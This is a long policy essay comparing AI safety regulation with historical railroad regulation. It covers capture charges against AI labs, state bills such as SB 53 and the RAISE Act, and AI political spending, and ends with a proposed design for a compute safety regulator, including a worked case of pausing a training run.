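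The last case, a realistic one, is a government that asks a provider to drop a firm. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the administration has fought in court to keep the designation. When the June letter arrived, some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic again. Conner thinks the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

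The letter fails the test whichever view is right, because it applied no standard that Anthropic could have read beforehand and gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government's best argument is that it needs to act quickly. The nuclear waste dispute lasted more than three years, from the first complaints in 1976 to the court's decision in December 1979, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in that time. A law could let an order take effect the same day and require the government to justify it to a judge soon afterward. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

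Suppose an official informally suggests that Amazon stop renting chips to a lab that has criticized the president. Amazon has large government contracts, so it might find it easiest to agree. It could probably do so today by letting the lab's contract run out. Under a common-carrier duty, Amazon would be breaking the law if it dropped the lab without a legal order, and its lawyers could tell the official so.

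## Whether AI companies seek regulation to shut out rivals

Anthropic lost its newest models for almost three weeks in 2026 and still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its critics think leading labs promote safety rules because the rules burden start-ups and open-weight developers more than they burden the labs. This explanation resembles Kolko's account of railroad regulation.

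### The charge and the replies

The charge that AI companies seek regulation to shut out rivals spread in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Within weeks the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

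The best-known accusation of this kind came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time. On October 14, 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

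Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published a rebuttal pointing out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. OpenAI had similarly proposed in 2023 that projects below a high capability threshold should need no license.

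The accusers had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was publishing open-weight models that a licensing agency might have stopped. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that allege regulatory capture when it suits them. The charge may still be true, but the accusers' interests are a reason to look at what each company did when legislators wrote bills.

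### Who wrote the laws and who fought them

The best evidence that railroads wanted regulation is the Elkins Act of 1903, which a railroad's lawyer drafted. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that an AI lab drafted any of the three main state bills on AI safety.

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the strictest. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, to take reasonable measures against critical harm and to hire outside auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of its successor bill. It would also have made operators of computing clusters check whether customers planned to train such a model. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought it, Pluribus News reported. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the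 bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

OpenAI's opposition to the state bill is some evidence against the claim that it wanted licensing to keep rivals out. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's letter calls for federal rules instead of what its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called "a patchwork of state laws". Many railroad executives had preferred federal regulation for similar reasons, and an OpenAI executive later cited railroads as an industry in which America had done best with nationwide rules. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no such law rather than a state one.

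Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and it passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and endorsed it only days before final passage. Anthropic had real influence, but far too little to make it "principally responsible" for state regulation. The record is incomplete because Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for his correspondence with industry, and legislative officials declined to release it.

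New York's RAISE Act shows the industry's influence more clearly. Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave early drafts to the top AI companies. In *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he told Transformer that some commented in detail, while some Californian venture capital groups declined to comment and later spent money trying to defeat it. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

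The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, before she signed it in December. A representative of the trade group Tech:NYC had asked for a law closer to California's, and the group had recently held a fundraiser for Hochul, according to The American Prospect. Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for her. The sponsors accepted most of her changes.

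Both laws became weaker in similar ways:

| | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, as passed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, agreed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for full duties, besides model size | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million |
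| Stolen model weights | Developer must report the theft | Only if it causes death or injury | Developer must report the theft | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Strongest provision | Outside audits from 2030 | Removed | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Removed |

This looks much more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened, than like an effort to keep out competitors. Industry groups wanted weaker rules, spent money to get them and largely succeeded. Harm to the public is harder to prove. A poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, but presumably few of them had a view on when a company should report stolen weights. Hochul may also have sincerely wanted New York's law to match California's. The strongest case for harm is the loss of California's audits, because Newsom's own expert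 group had stressed independent evaluation.

### Federal preemption and the 2026 campaigns

Many of the same companies and investors wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Two attempts failed in 2025 because members of both parties objected, according to NOTUS. The companies and investors then put money into elections, mostly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums.

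Leading the Future wants light federal rules that replace state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit in Public First's network (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Even with that restriction, Anthropic's gift can still help fund campaigns, because paying for a group's other work frees its remaining donations for them.

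Supporters of regulation outspent the industry side, at least early on. By June they had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with the industry's $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The largest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

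Meta put another $65 million into two committees of its own, mostly to support friendly candidates for state office. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of campaign filings, lists both committees as dormant.

The spending contradicts the idea that AI companies as a group want regulation, and it makes Anthropic's case unusual. By paying for a campaign to regulate its own industry, Anthropic has gone further than most railroad executives of the 1880s, who mainly endorsed the principle of regulation when Congress asked them.

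### Which developers pay

Safety rules can protect large companies even if they apply equally to everyone. If compliance cost every lab $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a lab that earns $500 million and 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. A large lab could therefore gain from a rule that raised its own costs.

SB 53 avoids most of this problem by exempting small developers. It applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $190 million at October 2026 rental prices, so an ordinary start-up is exempt. A developer above that threshold that earns $500 million or less must publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only developers that earn more than $500 million must publish a full safety plan and risk assessments.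 Anthropic's letter of support praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to shut out start-ups.

Some opponents of SB 53 wanted it to cover more small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill regulated developers by size and would miss dangerous models from small companies, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Yet Gizmodo reports that legislators had lightened the duties of smaller companies partly at the technology industry's request.

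The trade groups had a point about safety, since a lab with no revenue can still build a dangerous model. But dropping the revenue test would not have caught the DeepSeek model best known at the time. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so

**6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

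That is about a thirtieth of the threshold.

Start-ups and open-weight developers had better reason to worry about SB 1047. A developer can't control what others do with a model they have downloaded, so a duty to prevent critical harm is riskier for a company that publishes its weights. The Markup (2024) reported that the industry's campaign prominently featured objections on behalf of open source and start-ups. But that bill, too, covered only very expensive models, and the most prominent American publisher of large open-weight models was Meta, a large company.

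The original RAISE Act would have affected a few rich start-ups. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a lab thought to be training large models without any revenue. The original test, based on training costs, would probably have covered the lab, but the $500 million revenue test that replaced it does not. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, had invested in the lab, as had the firm of Ron Conway, another opponent. They may not have had this lab in mind, but the change clearly helped companies like it.

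### What nobody has measured about entry

If safety laws shut out rivals, fewer companies would try to build frontier models after the laws take effect, or investors would demand better terms from those that do. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and its effects would be hard to separate from those of chip shortages and training costs. Wei and colleagues interviewed one economist who thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

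The share-price method that economists used on the railroads is not much help. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and one state law would barely move the shares of a company as large as Alphabet. Better evidence would come from what labs spend on compliance and from whether companies avoid crossing the revenue threshold.

Large labs' gains from weakening the bills are easier to see. New York's agreed amendment would cut the maximum penalty for a large lab that repeatedly broke the law from $30 million to $3 million. Large labs could also use much the same safety documents in both states.

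### Judging the companies separately

The charge that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups is weak, because it supported California's SB 53, which exempts nearly all of them. The charge that it wants to raise its large competitors' costs is more plausible. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it and other labs already followed, and that without the law, labs might cut back on safety to compete. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices made law because this costs them little and forces competitors to match them.

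The Pennsylvania Railroad had the same motive when it sought federal rules on explosives, and those rules served the public as well as the company. Anthropic's support for SB 53 probably also serves both its own interests and safety. Pushing for rules that its rivals could not meet and that did little for safety would be stronger evidence of capture.

OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing is stronger evidence that it sought regulation to shut out rivals than anything it has done since. It opposed SB 1047, and in an August 2025 letter about California's rules, it compared state AI regulation to a law that might have slowed the Space Race (OpenAI, 2025). Brockman's donations were personal, but they went to the campaign against state rules. OpenAI may have changed its mind about licensing, or it may have supported the idea only while it was unlikely to be adopted.

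Google and Meta have mostly resisted binding state rules, so the charge of seeking regulation to shut out rivals barely applies to them. Microsoft also sent California legislators a long letter on SB 1047, which The Markup counts among the industry's efforts against the bill. Critics can more fairly accuse these companies of trying to weaken safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz often says it speaks for start-ups, but it fought bills that exempted most of them.

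### What researchers have found about capture

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three of the sessions included any discussion of companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured.

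The experts mentioned these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The sample was small and included no one then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also took place before the fights over all three state bills. They are better evidence of what experts worried about than of how often each method worked.

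Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 "mechanisms of capture" in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common argument used for capture was that regulation stifles innovation, which again suggests that companies want fewer rules. But the mechanisms include hyping a technology and complaining of unfair treatment, neither of which shows that a company changed a policy. The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two readers coded each article, and before discussing their differences they agreed completely on only 21 articles and identified no mechanisms in common on 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

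In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have cited the most evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not use comments alone to capture regulators through information. They did not study private meetings, where a company could share evidence that nobody else sees.

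### Regulators who need the labs

A regulator can come to depend on the labs even if no company lobbies for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues in its chapter on capture that officials who know they lack expertise ask the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer. SB 53 increases this dependence because the state will learn about a model's risks mainly from its developer. The Interstate Commerce Commission had a similar problem before it controlled the railroads' accounting.

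Regulators can also become dependent on the industry through their staff. One expert interviewed for Wei and colleagues' study compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists were independent of the industry. Another expected officials who wrote the first AI rules to be in great demand at AI companies. An official who hopes for such a job may avoid offending those companies, but one who has never worked with the technology may write rules that don't work. Other interviewees did not yet consider the movement of staff between government and industry a major problem.

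*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator because it could be captured. It also warns that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies might use such a regulator to protect themselves from AI. Railroads used the ICC in this way against trucks, a newer competitor, which supports that worry. But the paper also observes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage without seeking new ones, so avoiding a new regulator would not prevent capture.

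### A government with money in chips

The federal government now has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a rule to implement the agreement. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on such chips as they passed through the United States. The government also agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion.

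A 25% share of $10 billion in chip sales to China would bring the Treasury $2.5 billion, which officials would have to give up if they decided the sales were too dangerous. The government's stake in Intel creates a different conflict, because the government would profit from chip rules that favored Intel over TSMC or Samsung.

A ban like the one on ICC commissioners' financial interests would address AI officials' personal investments. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them the official still had a stake in a company while in office. But such a ban would not cover shares and revenue that belong to the government itself.

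These arrangements are capture only if the industry sought the change in policy. Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell chips to China, but it had no obvious reason to want to share the revenue. The government's interest in chip companies has also not made it friendly to every lab, as its treatment of Anthropic in June showed. The government's November limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies serve a security purpose, but they could also bring in money if some of those companies buy approved chips instead.

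## Design lessons for a compute safety regulator

### Safety without a stake in profits

A government that takes a share of chip revenue has a reason to overlook the dangers of selling chips. Congress put the Interstate Commerce Commission in a similar position in 1920 by making it responsible for railroad earnings, and the Commission later protected railroads from competition by trucks and barges. A compute safety regulator should therefore have no duty to promote AI or protect investors' returns, and its budget should not rise with chip sales.

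Existing bodies mix oversight of AI with promotion of it. The US center that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. The center's new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the 2024 AI Act, also has staff who promote AI in Europe.

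Critics of mixed duties often cite the Minerals Management Service, which collected federal revenue from offshore oil and also policed its safety. The Interior Department replaced it after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book on capture, report research finding that voters and legislators, as well as the oil industry, had pushed the agency toward the industry's side. Voters and legislators had also given it aims that may have been incompatible. A separate safety agency would still have faced a public that wanted both cheap oil and safe drilling.

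The railroad era also produced a counterexample, the Bureau of Animal Industry. It resisted capture even though its department promoted farming, probably because meat exporters needed strict inspection. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a duty to protect an industry's earnings corrupts a regulator, but weaker evidence that every duty to promote an industry does.

### Powers that courts will uphold

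In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could not set rates, because the 1887 Act did not clearly grant that power. The Court returned to this way of reading statutes in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence cited the 1897 case as precedent. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended a forty-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, although Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

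A compute law should name each power, such as demanding billing records, entering a data center or pausing a training run, and state who may use it and for how long. It should also expressly let the agency change the threshold for regulating a run. If the law merely told the agency to make AI safe, a lab could argue that Congress had never authorized the agency to stop a billion-dollar project. The agency should also plan to seek its fines in court, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury.

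A regulator with precisely defined powers may be unable to act on dangers that nobody foresaw. The coupler law of 1893, for instance, did not address many of the other accidents that killed trainmen. Expressly delegating authority to the regulator reduces this problem but does not remove it. The case for precision is still strong, since the Commission lost in court because its powers were imprecise, and courts now apply a similar test.

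Defining a regulator's powers precisely does not protect the officials who use them from being removed. The 1887 Act let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Congress gave many later commissions similar protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably covers any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues in the government's name. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve the same day because of its distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

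According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. If three of five members come from the president's party, a four-vote rule requires at least one member from outside it to agree. But a president who wanted no regulation could fire the other two members and leave their seats empty, and the commission would be unable to act. These rules are therefore better at preventing excessive regulation than inaction.

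CAISSI shows what a regulator without secure leadership might look like. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. ABC News also reports, citing two former officials, that the government recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more prominence and money, but mine safety research cited by Moss and Carpenter found that political appointees measurably affected a regulator's actions, beyond the industry's influence.

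### No power over entry or prices

After 1920 the Commission did much of its damage by setting minimum rates and deciding who could enter trucking. A compute safety regulator needs neither power. The law should forbid it to set prices, limit the number of companies or consider whether a newcomer would hurt existing firms.

A safety license brings back some control over entry, because a company that needs permission to train a model can't compete without it. The James Madison Institute raises a related objection to government vetting before release: an administration that can block a lab's revenue can demand concessions, which might start with safety and later extend to what the model may say. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal that borrows from bank regulation, also lists abuse by the regulator among the dangers of its approach, and notes that AI proposals rarely address it.

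How much a license restricts entry depends heavily on its terms. Under the 1935 Act, a new trucking company generally had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. A safety license can depend only on whether the applicant meets published conditions, and can take effect automatically if the agency does not answer within ten days. For most training runs, the agency could require only registration and keep the power to stop a run that broke a rule. Small labs would still find compliance harder to afford than large ones. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests matching the requirements to a model's capability and offering open-source compliance tools.

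Stopping a run may come too late if someone has already stolen the model. Congress could therefore require advance permission, but only for runs above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would cost about $1.9 billion at October 2026 compute rental prices, so the requirement would affect few start-ups.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a different kind of license. The government would license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find technical methods that met the government's goals. This might help a slow government keep up, but companies would be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

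The trucking record is strong evidence against giving a regulator power over entry and minimum prices. It is much less useful for judging a narrow safety license, and nobody has yet measured how such a license would affect entry into AI.

### Standards that an inspector can check

Railroad inspectors could check couplers and cattle by looking at them, but judging whether a rate was reasonable could take years. A compute regulator should prefer rules it can check directly. It can count the chips in a cluster, calculate how much computing a customer has used, and find out whether a lab ran the required tests and secured its model's weights. Its inspectors should be able to enter data centers and read the logs themselves. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argues that voluntary accident reports from companies are insufficient and that reporting should be mandatory,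 with a power to investigate.

Measurements of compute are a better guide to a model's size than to its danger. A lab could pass every required test and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon, because nobody had thought to test for that weapon. The regulator could enforce measurable rules before any harm occurs, and courts could apply a vaguer duty of reasonable care afterward.

Direct inspection also needs money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost 19 times CAISSI's annual budget. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew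 a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the center may hire. If one expert costs $400,000 a year, including overhead, $20 million pays for 50 experts and leaves nothing for computing.

A regulator's funding and legal powers don't always go together. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute without legal power to make companies hand over their models. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

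A regulator with its own experts is also harder to capture. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that three public health agencies were more independent of industry than the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had also built up their own scientific expertise. Together with the coupler and cattle laws, this research fairly strongly supports measurable standards and skilled inspectors, although parts of the railroad and meat industries also gained from strict rules.

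### Published decisions and funded challengers

Published railroad rates exposed secret rebates, but they also helped railroads match each other's prices. A safety regulator can avoid that problem by publishing its decisions and leaving prices alone. It should publish its conditions for approval and explain every refusal and exemption.

Washington has lately done nearly the opposite. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finalized its framework for powerful models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules.

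Publishing a report on a model's flaws could help attackers, and publishing a report on a training run could reveal to a lab's rivals what it is building. The agency could publish each decision and its legal basis immediately but hold back technical details until the lab had fixed the flaw. The evidence that publicity prevents capture is suggestive. Moss and Carpenter point to the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's objections after reports about Love Canal, a polluted neighborhood in New York State. A routine notice about an exemption will seldom attract that much attention.

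Someone therefore has to read the notices and be able to contest them. Organized shippers helped defeat the rate increases of 1910, but Huntington argues that the Commission turned to the railroads for support once shippers lost interest. A compute law should let rivals, researchers and members of the public file complaints that the agency must answer. It should also fund a public advocate with engineers and access to confidential records. The Constitution limits federal courts to people with a concrete injury, so Congress can't give everyone a right to sue. This would make the advocate's role inside the agency very important.

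Inviting written comments is not enough, even though universities and civil society groups include more evidence in theirs than businesses do. In a study of 854 federal rules described by Tran and colleagues, agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they referred to comments. Other research they review finds that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so industry supplies more evidence than the companies' own comments suggest.

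Rivals may abuse a right to object. A large lab could use it to delay a start-up, much as railroads used the Commission against truckers. The law could let a rival challenge another lab's exemption, but not argue that a new training run would hurt its own business. Moss and Carpenter review research suggesting that consumer representatives work best when they have a common purpose and expertise. The value of paying outsiders to challenge an AI regulator is largely untested.

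### In-house and foreign compute

Congress extended the Commission's authority to trucks and barges, and the Commission used it to shield railroads from competition. But a safety rule that ignores substitutes is easy to evade. Suppose a lab does 60% of a 1.2 × 10²⁶-operation training run in its own data center and 40% on rented chips. Neither site reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law should count all the computing in a training run, wherever it takes place, and apply the same safety duties to private data centers as to cloud companies.

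The regulator should not try to equalize costs the way the Commission did when it kept railroad, truck and barge rates in proportion. If a new company can train models safely at half the price, it should get the benefit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes limiting compute rules to AI chips, which would keep the regulator out of most ordinary business computing.

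Foreign data centers are harder to inspect because American inspectors need permission to enter them. The United States could require foreign buyers of its advanced chips to accept inspection, but a country that makes its own chips could refuse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* expects uneven rules to create havens and recommends shared minimum standards, like the Basel standards for banks. It argues that agreement among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would help considerably.

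Trucking regulation is strong evidence that extending *price* control to substitutes protects incumbents. Whether broad safety coverage would do the same is unknown, but it could if newcomers couldn't afford to comply.

### Thresholds with review dates

The ICC took so long to value the railroads that prices had changed greatly before it finished. Compute thresholds go out of date even faster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that better chips and software lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. If better software halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. If the price of renting computing stayed the same, the model's cost would fall from about $190 million to $48 million, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover it. If the agency lowered the threshold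 to match, it would also cover companies with harmless projects.

A training threshold also misses changes after training, when a model can often do better if it gets more computing time to work on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty methods of governing models while they run, in four settings that included domestic regulation and international agreements. No method was central to all four settings, and only one, keeping a model's operation within a particular jurisdiction, was central to three. Regulators therefore have no obvious single replacement for training thresholds.

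The agency should have to review its threshold every year, with the old figure staying in force until it adopts a new one. If the threshold expired instead, companies could benefit from delaying the review. The EU's AI Act has some of this flexibility. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the European Commission change that figure.

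Frequent reviews would give companies repeated chances to weaken the rule. But Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarize, think reviewing old rules makes capture more expensive, because companies must keep spending to preserve what they won. There is good reason to expect thresholds to become outdated, but little evidence on which of these effects is larger.

### A regulator built on these lessons

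The federal government has not settled on a compute safety regulator. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and progressives envisioned a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Six days later, the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president said the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

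Suppose Congress instead creates a Compute Safety Board. The Senate confirms its five members, no more than three of whom can be from one party. Three votes are enough to stop a training run, but granting an exemption or weakening a standard takes four. The Board has inspectors, a public advocate and $100 million a year, the sum Obernolte proposed for CAISSI. It has no authority over prices. Anyone planning a run of 10²⁶ operations or more must register it and prove who controls it, and cloud providers must report any customer whose identity they can't verify.

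A cloud provider in Virginia has rented 20,000 H100 chips to a customer for a 145-day run that will reach 10²⁶ operations. On day 30 it discovers that the customer's identity papers are forged. The customer has already used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and spent about $39 million. The case then proceeds on this timetable:

| Deadline after discovery | Who decides | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
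| 1 hour | Cloud provider | Forged papers, billing records | Reports the run and blocks copying of the model |
| 6 hours | Board's duty officer | The report, a calculation of the run's final size | May pause the run for up to 72 hours |
| 3 days | Board, by three votes | Inspectors' findings, the customer's reply | Ends the pause or extends it to 14 days |
| 10 days | Federal judge | The Board's record, arguments from both sides | Upholds, narrows or cancels the order |
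| 14 days | Board, by three votes | Proof of who owns and pays for the run | Lets the run resume or ends it |

The legal ground for stopping a run of this size is that nobody knows who controls it, and the duty officer must state this in the notice. The officer does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Before the run stops, the provider saves a copy of the half-trained model so the customer doesn't lose its work.

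Congress can probably allow a short pause before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterward. A pause is less drastic than destruction, but a customer's lawyers would argue that an unidentified owner is less obviously dangerous than rotten food.

The customer can reply to the Board without revealing its identity to the cloud provider, which may be a competitor. Suppose the customer is an American start-up whose agent forged the papers to hide its investors. If it proves who its owners are and meets the published safety standards, the Board must let the run resume, though it may seek a fine for the forgery. If the owner is a company based in Shenzhen, the Board refers the case to the Commerce Department, which enforces the November 2026 rule on remote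 access to chips. If nobody comes forward, the Board ends the run and keeps the saved model sealed until the appeal period ends.

Suppose the start-up identifies itself and openly plans to train a model with no safeguards. The Board can stop the training run only under a published standard that covers the danger. If no such standard exists, the Board must either let the run continue while it writes one or ask Congress for a broader emergency power.

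The customer can ask the judge for an earlier hearing and take the judge's decision to a federal appeals court. The public advocate attends even when the judge hears secret evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic arbitrary and after the fact, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

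### Where the lessons conflict

The timetable puts speed ahead of agreement between the political parties. Three members from the president's party could pause a critic's training run, and the critic might wait ten days for a judge. Requiring four votes would make that abuse harder, but a single vacancy or one cautious member could keep a dangerous run going. Three votes seems right for a short pause because the customer can restart from the saved copy. A longer order should need the judge's approval.

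A mistaken 14-day pause would waste more than $18 million, because the customer's chips cost about $1.3 million a day at $2.74 per chip-hour. If the Board had to pay that from its own budget, one mistake would use nearly a fifth of its annual funding, and its officers might hesitate to order any pause. The Treasury should pay instead, with the amount on the public record.

Security limits how open the Board can be. A judge may need to see intelligence about who is behind a shell company, and showing it to the customer could expose the source. A lawyer with a security clearance could see the evidence on the customer's behalf but, unable to discuss it with the customer, may miss an innocent explanation that only the customer could supply. The Board should therefore give the customer at least a summary of the allegation, and never use secrecy to hide the rule it is applying.

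The Board also needs people who understand large training runs, and many of them work for the labs. Banning its engineers from joining a lab for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also discourage good applicants. Higher pay, a shorter ban for junior staff and stricter rules for senior officials look like a reasonable compromise. Nobody at the Board should hold shares in the companies it inspects. The Board could also assign an internal "devil's advocate" to argue against its usual view, an idea Moss and Carpenter take from James Kwak's work on regulators who come to share an industry's outlook.

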